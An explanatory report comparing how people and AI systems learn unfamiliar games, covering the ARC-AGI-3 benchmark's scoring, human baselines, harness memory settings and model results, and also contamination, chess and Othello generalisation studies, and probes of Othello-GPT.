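In the brain's visual areas, the strongest models' predictions correlated with the measured activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, where 1 would be perfect. The best of the other systems were below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation, though brain scans are noisy and earlier studies of people listening to stories found similar values. Networks with the same design but random weights did far worse, so the match depends on what the models learned in training.

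The predictions hardly changed when the researchers cut the models' record of past play to a tenth, or when they added or removed hints about the game. Botos and colleagues therefore conclude that they measured how the models represent the current situation, not how they learn or plan. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best but was not the best player. EMPA did poorly in this comparison partly because the researchers could use only its guesses about the rules, not its exploration or planning.

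### Text, hints and earlier reading

The models had several advantages over the people in the scanner. They received exact coordinates as text and could reread the whole session, while people had to watch the screen and remember. The game also paused while a model was thinking, but people had to react as enemies moved. In the main comparison, the models' instructions included a general description of how such games work and hints about discovering rules. People knew only that an object's colour and symbol did not indicate its role.

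The hints can't explain everything, because DeepSeek V3.2 worked out Zelda in a run without them. Text also isn't always an advantage, because a person can see at a glance that a wall blocks the way, whereas a model has to infer it from a list of coordinates.

Pretraining is harder to allow for. The models were trained on an unknown amount of text about video games, possibly including these ones, whose code is public. People also brought a lifetime of experience, which raises the earlier dispute over evolution and pretraining again. Both groups, though, started with broad knowledge and had to find out what the colours meant. Double DQN and EfficientZero V2 had no such background, so the large gap between them and the reasoning models doesn't show which has the better learning method.

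### Actions, hours or a lifetime

How the learners compare depends on whether experience is measured in steps or in time. On a typical level, a person first wins after 73 steps, DeepSeek V3.2 after 71 and Double DQN after 4,657. If the person made three moves a second, DeepSeek thought for 20 seconds before each move and Double DQN ran 1,000 steps a second, the first win would take the person about 24 seconds, DeepSeek about 24 minutes and Double DQN about 5 seconds.

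To compare total experience, suppose the person is 30 and has been awake for 175,000 hours, and that DeepSeek trained on 10 trillion words. A person would need about 670 million hours to read that much. Double DQN had no prior training, and the person would take 26 minutes to play the 4,657 steps it trained on.

| Measure | Person | DeepSeek V3.2 | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before the first win | 73 | 71 | 4,657 |
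| Time before the first win | 24 seconds | 24 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total experience | 175,000 hours | 670 million hours | 26 minutes |

The person and DeepSeek need about the same number of steps, while Double DQN needs far more. Double DQN takes much less time than the other two, and DeepSeek takes the most. Double DQN has also needed by far the least total experience, and DeepSeek has needed almost 4,000 times as much as the person.

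The last row is the least certain because an hour of reading, an hour of living and an hour of playing one small game aren't equivalent. Very little of the reading or living has anything to do with finding a key. The figure for Double DQN also excludes its practice on earlier levels and the researchers' search through 256 combinations of settings for each game.

When an opponent uses a new trick, every failed attempt hurts the player, so the number of attempts is usually a better measure of learning speed than clock time, though clock time matters in real-time games. The best reasoning models learned these small games in about as many attempts as people did.

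## Tests built from games without instructions

Botos and colleagues gave their models a list of the objects on the screen and, in the main comparison, hints about how such games work. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, get neither and have to work out what the controls do, how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind Chollet's earlier puzzle benchmarks. At launch, the best model scored less than 1%, but by November another model had scored 100%.

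### What a player sees

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games that its own designers created. Each appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press up to five keys, undo their last move or click on a cell. The game then shows the new grid, sometimes after a short animation, and waits for the next move, so quick reactions don't help. Players can restart a level at any time, but this counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes.

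People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. Models are told which actions are available but not what those actions do. Their instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They assume that players understand objects, simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and that some things on the screen may have goals of their own. The games therefore resemble the disguised ones that Dubey and colleagues used, and a lifetime of video games gives people less of an advantage than usual, although they still know what levels and obstacles are. The foundation also keeps the games' names secret and uses codes such as ls20, because a name could reveal the goal.

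Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To make sure that players can't win by luck alone, the foundation tests levels with programs that make random moves, and aims for a success rate below one in 10,000 attempts. It is more lenient with first levels, and random moves solve the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

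New games also have to differ from existing ones. The designers consider two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. ARC Prize tests AI companies' models on another 55, the semi-private set. These games pass through the companies' servers during testing, so some information about them might leak despite agreements not to keep the data. The last 55 games are fully private and are used for a competition.

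Scores on the public games are a poor guide to scores on the private and semi-private ones. The technical paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Developers can also prepare their systems for the public games. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves people had made.

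### How people did

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game, and testers stopped them after 30 minutes at most. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%". This means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried, not that the average person finishes every game. The foundation dropped or revised games that fewer than two people could finish.

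ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. These add up to 145 successful attempts out of 342, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Many people who didn't finish gave up, and across all the games ARC Prize tested, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle values, so if four people needed 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions, the baseline would be 20. People who never reached or completed the level don't count, so on hard late levels the baseline is the median of a fairly capable group.

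But the $5 bonus rewarded people for finishing, regardless of how many actions they took, so some could probably have used fewer if they had tried.

Until April 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, comparing models with the second-best person on each level. It changed the baseline because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could ruin a player's chance of matching it. The change, together with a higher limit on level scores, raised results by only about half a percentage point.

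### How the score works

ARC Prize calls its measure relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for level *l* is *h* actions and a system completes the level in *a* actions, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. If people take 20 actions and the system takes 40, the score is (20/40)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. (The formula printed in the technical paper also squares the 1.15, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

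Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*, the game score is

$$\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

Here is an invented game with five levels, to keep the numbers small.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
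|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 115% | 4 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The total is 8.35 out of a possible 15, so the game score is about 56%. The system could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, without completing the fifth level, however fast it was on the first four. The final result is the average of the scores for all the games.

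*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the squaring as a penalty on exploration, since an action that teaches the player something lowers the score as much as a wasted one. This is true of individual levels, but exploring on early levels lowers the game's total score less than exploring on later ones, which have larger weights. In a six-level game, the first level counts for 1/21 of the score, so a system that used five times as many actions as people there and matched them on every other level would still score about 95%.

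RHAE does little to distinguish weak players from one another. With six levels per game, a system that matched people on the first level of every tenth game and completed no other levels would score about 0.5%. A system that completed every level of every game but needed 14 times as many actions as people would score about the same if it were allowed to continue, but ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number.

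The forum post *momom2's Shortform* complains, mostly fairly, that RHAE's design guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything slightly worse and cannot measure superhuman play. A system that needed half as many actions as people on every level would score 100%, the same as one that only matched them.

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for an hour between moves without losing points. It measures how much a player learns per action rather than per unit of time.

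### From half a percent to 100%

At the launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of four leading models, with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the change of baseline, the technical paper put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored lower, with 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

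Scores then rose quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2, released in November, at 100%. All these scores are for the semi-private games.

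Not every model does well on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scores 2.55% on it, compared with 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier puzzle collections. In those puzzles, the player sees a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples that someone else has chosen and still be bad at finding one by experiment.

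In ARC-AGI-3, the largest models learned games they had not been told how to play, and needed about as few actions as people did. This contradicts what critics in the debate over data expected, which was that more training would raise scores on known games but barely change them on new ones. Checks on memorisation are needed to establish whether the models had practised on many similar games beforehand.

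The results also don't settle whether AI has reached human-level general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had this ability.

### What the harness remembers

GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Since the model's weights don't change during the test, it can use what it has learned about a game only if the harness passes that information back to it.

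OpenAI raised the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again why it had made those moves.

The harness also discarded the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 grids. In the public game vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 alone. A model could therefore reach the later levels with no record of the first, which introduced the basics.

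OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has become too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. From the human records, OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on those games, about ten percentage points more than the model.

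The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

#### What ARC Prize allows

ARC Prize kept its harness, the software around the model, plain because someone who knows the games can build a lot of their own ingenuity into it, and the score then partly measures that person's work. The foundation wanted to test the model as it would test an unprepared member of the public.

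The technical paper supports this policy with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. tr87 is an odd example, though, because the paper doesn't list it among the three games the researchers targeted. If the researchers hadn't seen it, the harness helped greatly with one new game and not at all with another.

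The Duke harness let the model write short programs to search the complete record of what it had seen and done. It didn't contain solutions to the games.

Chollet made a similar distinction in his answer to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that people designed for the benchmark or that contain knowledge about it, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

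Since then, ARC Prize has reported results from two setups. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while a Provider Adapter lets it use its provider's memory features, such as saved reasoning and compaction. The table covers only semi-private games and combines ARC Prize's figures with the Standard scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the three newest models.

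| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't show which harness Claude Fable 5.2 used to score 97.7%. It was presumably the Provider Adapter, since Faisal reports that the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

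#### Model or memory?

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness, so the model itself had improved greatly in two months. GPT-5.6 Sol also had saved reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment but reached only 38.3%, although that was on the public games. Astra's score of 99.9% required both the better model and the better memory.

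Constantin is right about a misleading comparison that spread after the launch. Many reports, including one from the same outlet, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score comes from a Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that a model without memory uses extra reasoning to reconstruct its earlier thoughts before each move. On the Standard harness, which doesn't keep those thoughts, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, which does, the same change made hardly any difference because the scores were already above 98%. The costs are consistent with this explanation, as the 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run without it cost about $26,000.

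But saved reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little or no private reasoning to save. Perhaps a fuller record of the game was enough, or perhaps Astra did some of its reasoning in its visible replies.

Whether a model should keep its memory during a test depends on the test's purpose. If the test is meant to measure whether the model can adapt to something new, it makes little sense to remove the memory it would normally use to adapt. People remembered their own thoughts throughout a game, and would have done much worse if they had forgotten them after every move. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning doesn't give it anyone else's knowledge of the game.

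The Standard harness is useful for comparing companies because it runs all their models with the same software. But scores on it also depend on how well a model writes notes to itself, which may explain why Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra there. The same software may also still favor some models over others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize's July test used an older connection to GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked features Anthropic's models already had.

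Researchers also disagree about how much the text format matters. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. The technical paper rejects perception as the obstacle because Opus 4.6 did so well on tr87 from the same text. That result shows that a model can read the grids of one game, but a model may still need many steps to work out from 4,096 symbols that two shapes match, which a person sees at a glance.

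### Writing the game's rules as a program

Several of the systems built for ARC-AGI-3 turn the game into a programming problem. In outline, they work like this:

1. The model makes some moves and records the grid before and after each one.
2. It writes a program that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
3. It runs the program on all the recorded moves. If a prediction is wrong, it revises the program.
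4. When the program reproduces the whole record, the model uses it to search for a sequence of moves that should complete the level.
5. It plays those moves in the real game. If something unexpected happens, it adds the new grids to the record and returns to the second step.

Suppose a system presses the third key three times and sees a blue square move right each time. It might write a rule that the key always moves the square one cell to the right. If it then presses the key when the square is beside a grey cell and the square stays still, the rule no longer matches the record, and the system has to add that grey cells block movement. It can revise the rule without making another move.

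This method helps a system score well on RHAE, which doesn't count moves made inside the program. A system can try a million moves in its simulation and then play the best ten. EMPA, the agent that Tsividis and colleagues built, learned in a similar way but had to choose its rules from a language the researchers supplied. Lehrach and colleagues' program-writing system needed written rules for the game. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to find the rules and also guess the goal, because predicting the next grid won't reveal the goal until the system has won at least once.

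*Schema* (2026) describes an agent of this type, tested on all 183 levels of the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists others that scored 99% to 100% on the public games, the cheapest for about $400. One of them, Retrodict, uses an action to test a rule only after the rule explains everything recorded so far. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores. Its warning about public games also applies to them, because the developers could look at the games while building their systems.

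GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a harness prompting it to. ARC Prize reports that Astra described the games as compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. Its notes look much more like the model-building that Lake and colleagues described than like pattern recognition, even though Astra was trained on massive amounts of data.

### Small systems on hidden games

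The ARC Prize competition has stricter rules than the public leaderboard. Entrants never see the fully private games, and their systems have to finish within nine hours on one graphics processor. The systems also run without an internet connection, so they can't use the large models that companies offer online.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a research company, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the Duke harness, won the best paper prize.

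Much had changed since a preview competition in the summer of 2025, which Tufa Labs also won, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its small network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could stop trying useless ones. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, mapped the situations it had reached and the moves between them. Both systems needed some learning but hardly any understanding, because, according to the technical paper, they explored as many possibilities as they could to find a win by chance.

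Hand-made tools haven't always helped. At an earlier stage of the 2026 competition, ARC Prize gave a prize to an entry based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that struggled to use long records in rock-paper-scissors. The entry did best with all the tools its author had added switched off. The author also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

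All these systems came from developers who were preparing for ARC-AGI-3. A score of 72.56% on unseen games therefore shows that a small system can adapt to new games of a kind its developers expected. This is a weaker claim than the one ARC Prize makes for general-purpose models.

Other entrants use test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights during the test by practising on the few examples that come with a new puzzle. This method raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles to 53.5% in 2024, and helped a team from the chip company Nvidia win the following year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%. In 2026, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on that competition's public leaderboard.

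Test-time training shows that an already trained system can change its behavior during a test after a handful of examples. KataGo's developers could in principle use the same method after a lost game. But a lost game shows only that something went wrong, without the worked examples of the right answer that a puzzle provides.

### How other tests compare

AI GameStore (a collection of simplified popular games by Ying and colleagues) and the experiment by Botos and colleagues tested different combinations of conditions from ARC-AGI-3.

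| | ARC-AGI-3 | AI GameStore | Botos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 135 original games | 100 remakes of popular games | 7 titles with nine levels each |
| What the model is told | Available actions | Description of the game | List of objects and general hints |
| Does the game wait? | Yes, for every move | It pauses once a second | Yes, for every move |
| What it measures | Levels completed and actions used | Score after two minutes | Levels won and steps used |
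| Human result | 42% of attempts at public games finished | Median person = 100% | 75% of levels won |
| Best language model | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% (November 2026) | 8.5% of human median (early 2026) | DeepSeek V3.2, 65% (2026) |

The percentages in the last row measure different things, and the models' release dates matter even more. Slightly newer successors of the models in AI GameStore scored at most 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but models released half a year later scored nearly 100%. AI GameStore's 8.5% may therefore be badly out of date.

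The newest models may not have also caught up on AI GameStore, whose games demand timing and a steady series of actions every second. ARC-AGI-3 avoids these demands on purpose. A model that spends 20 seconds reasoning about each move could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but fail in a game that keeps running during those 20 seconds. But AI GameStore pauses its games while a model reasons, so neither test shows whether a model could keep up with a person in StarCraft or Dota.

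ARC-AGI-3 games are also short. Most people who finish one take minutes, whereas Togelius's proposed test would allow tens of hours. Botos and colleagues found that some models, when replaying a game, repeat their first winning route, including its detours. ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to detect this habit because nobody plays the same game twice. Later levels do test whether a player can use what it has learned, but in a new layout.

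Above all, none of the three tests has an opponent who thinks. An enemy in ARC-AGI-3 may chase the player, but it follows rules that a designer wrote in advance, so a player that works out those rules can keep relying on them. By contrast, Lee Sedol, MaNa and the people who attacked KataGo looked for situations their opponents would handle badly, and could change their plans when they stopped working.

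A test could combine the two problems by having a person and a model learn a game neither had seen before by playing each other, first for a few rounds and then for many. The harness would preserve all of the model's observations and reasoning. If the person found a trick that worked, the researchers could count how many more times it worked against the model.

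## Telling adaptation from memorised play

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games would mean much less if the model had, in effect, practised for them. Any test of adaptation has this problem, because a system can do well on new material without adapting.

Adaptation is hard to tell from memorised play partly because of contamination, where the training data include the test or something very close to it. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check for this. Removing exact copies of the test isn't enough, since a mirrored board or a reworded question in the training data can reveal the answer almost as well.

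Developers can also build in the answer, as Chollet warned. The program that replays people's moves on ARC-AGI-3's public games is an extreme example.

Training data that contains no copy of the test may still cover similar cases so widely that nothing in the test is really new, and this is harder to recognise than copying. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a small language model called KinGPT on 13.4 million chess positions, each paired with the best move. Nearly all the positions came from Lichess puzzles, and Tang excluded the test positions from that collection. KinGPT solved 74.5% of 300 new checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times as large that had trained on games, commentary and chess websites, solved 16.1%.

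Tang concludes that high puzzle scores mostly reflect pattern-matching. Another copy of KinGPT, trained only on positions from complete games between chess programs, found the best move in 2.2% of the test positions, and only 28% of its moves were legal. But it was trained on less than a two-hundredth as many positions as the first, so the amount of training may have mattered as much as the kind. Either way, solving new puzzles of a familiar type is only what Chollet calls local generalisation.

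### Changing a familiar game

Researchers can make memorised moves less useful by altering a game while keeping most of its rules. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network that doesn't look ahead to imitate Stockfish's moves in about 525 million positions from online games. Before training, they removed positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They therefore knew these boards were new to the network, which outsiders can't know about a commercial language model.

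| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The last column makes the network's opening play look worse than it is, because several first moves are usually about equally good. But with many knights on the board, the network still made legal moves nine times out of ten and almost never found the best move, so its ability to follow the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves.

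Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of the six players in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last against a related program that can play this variant. Nothing in its input indicated that Black's goal had changed, yet it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces usually helps in standard chess too.

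On Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, its rating put it above 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960, a much smaller drop than against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too. In Horde, however, the network's rating put it above only 8.4% of players.

This network had a frozen policy and received only the current board, so it couldn't learn from one game to the next. The experiment measures how well its existing skill transfers to an altered game. Such transfer is useful when an opponent tries something new, but it is different from learning after a defeat.

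#### Language models on random boards

General-purpose language models had more trouble with the rules. Because the models' training data wasn't available, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) estimated how familiar a position was likely to be. It used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones were made by playing ten random moves for each side, and any found in the database were discarded. The least familiar had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random.

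| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Illegal moves, familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Bishops move the same way on all these boards, so a player who had fully learned the rules shouldn't start breaking them when the board looks odd. Claude's figures exaggerate the problem because Pleiss and colleagues counted badly written moves as illegal, and these make up almost half of its illegal moves. But nearly all of Gemini's answers were well formed, and its illegal moves rose just as steeply.

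GPT-5 chose better moves when it reasoned more. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, the model's average loss fell from about 850 to 299 on the scattered boards and from about 50 to 12 on familiar boards. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge, because the proportional improvement was smaller on the scattered boards. But the absolute improvement was much larger there, which would be surprising if reasoning only helped the model remember.

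Nobody tested people on the same positions, and random boards may be harder to play well. That difficulty would explain weak moves better than illegal ones. The results also describe models from 2025 and early 2026, mostly at settings that limited their reasoning time.

### The Othello AI Arena

The players in the chess experiments could not explore the unfamiliar game before choosing a move. *The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) describes a competition that gives programs about 60 seconds to study an altered version of Othello. During that minute, a program can check which moves are legal and how each would change the board. It must then produce a strategy that uses at most about ten seconds of computing time per game. Entrants can practise on three public boards, but the evaluation uses hidden ones.

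Some boards are a different size or have blocked squares. Other variants change the rules, for example by letting captures pass across blocked squares, giving extra turns to the player with fewer discs, or awarding the win to whoever finishes with the fewest.

Kim reports only pilot results. A sample program played about 3,000 practice games against itself within the minute. On one altered board, its strategy beat some fixed programs but not the strongest. Programs generally played better on new board layouts than under subtle rule changes, which they often needed special code to detect. The sample program contains such code for captures across blocked squares and for extra turns, so it can pass those tests by recognising changes that its author expected. Kim proposes limiting program size and banning large pretrained models to reduce the value of such preparation.

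#### One human player

Kim compares the 3,000 practice games with the two to four that a person needs to learn a new variant. The human observations come from one graduate student, an experienced board-game player with a chess rating above 1800 but little experience of Othello. On a board where captures could cross blocked squares, the student noticed within two games that the usual rules no longer applied. On another board, the player with fewer discs got extra turns. The student saw players taking several turns in a row but concluded that they had earned them by moving quickly.

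The student learned very quickly but got a rule wrong. One strong player can't show how quickly people usually learn, or how often they make such mistakes. The student also didn't play under the programs' time limits. In YINSH, another unfamiliar game, the student took two or three games of about 15 minutes each to reach an intermediate level. That is at least half an hour, compared with the programs' one minute of analysis.

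Counting games is misleading too, because it leaves out the practice the student described, imagining moves and likely replies before playing. The program's practice games partly substituted for this mental practice, but they also gave it far more information about the real rules. A fair comparison would need many people, and separate counts for moves tried on the board and moves worked out in advance.

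### Right once or right every time

A system may also solve a problem once and fail on a slightly changed version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To limit contamination, the researchers wrote new starting questions for these groups and have published only about a fifth of the full set.

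Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 86%. The weakest models did far worse by this stricter standard.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that makes random mistakes on 3% of questions will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61%. The fall to 86% therefore doesn't prove that the models had memorised particular questions. Failing a repeat of the same question suggests unreliability, while always solving one version and always failing another suggests that the model relies on details that shouldn't matter. The 86% figure combines both kinds of failure.

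The exam has no opponents, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little in a game that a model receives as text. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores may be lower than on ordinary easy questions. But the difference between average and consistent success matters a great deal in games, because an opponent who finds the one version of a trick that works can use it every time, however well the model does against other versions.

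### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs that it keeps track of the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, without a board or rules, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. Its predictions were illegal 0.01% of the time.

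"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a model trained on Othello games had simply memorised them. It removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the model again. When tested on the removed games, the model predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It couldn't have memorised those sequences, but it may have seen some of the same boards in training, because different sequences can lead to the same board.

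Li and colleagues next trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts each square's contents from the numbers inside Othello-GPT. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they used an untrained model. So the trained model held information about the board, but that alone doesn't show that it used the information to choose moves.

The researchers tested whether the model used its internal board by changing that board. For example, if E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe read a black disc there. They left the list of earlier moves unchanged and let the model finish its prediction. If the model was using its internal board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position on that board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions.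 The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

Later work broadly supports the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler way to change the internal board, by recording discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that changing the internal board works mostly early in the game. Near the end, when few continuations remain, the model may rely on simpler statistical patterns.

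#### Using the board for something new

Othello-GPT uses its internal board for the task it was trained on, but a player facing a new strategy has to use what it knows for a new purpose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this. They trained networks on Othello games, then gave them small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

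On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 at treating identical boards alike, and the same network without Othello training scored 0.71. The training also lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. Other types of network learned to treat identical boards more alike, but most also became worse at telling different ones apart.

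When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves. KataGo may use a similar shortcut to judge groups of stones.

These networks are small and, unlike large reasoning models, can't try out a plan or write themselves notes. Even a system that represented the board perfectly could fail to detect that its opponent had found a trick, or to work out a response. Probing can help explain why a system fails to adapt, but we have to test it in play to find out whether it adapts.

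### What a convincing test would need

A test of whether a system can adapt to people's strategies would need six controls.

1. Someone should invent the strategies after the system's training has ended and its developers have finished the harness. Otherwise the system may have met them before, or the developers may have prepared for them. The ring attack on KataGo has been public since 2022, so a recent language model that knows how to stop it may simply have read about it.

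2. The system should have a fixed number of games. KataGo learned to stop each known attack after enough retraining, so eventual success says little about how quickly a system learns. The limit should also cover practice against copies or simulations, since a program can play thousands of such games in a minute.

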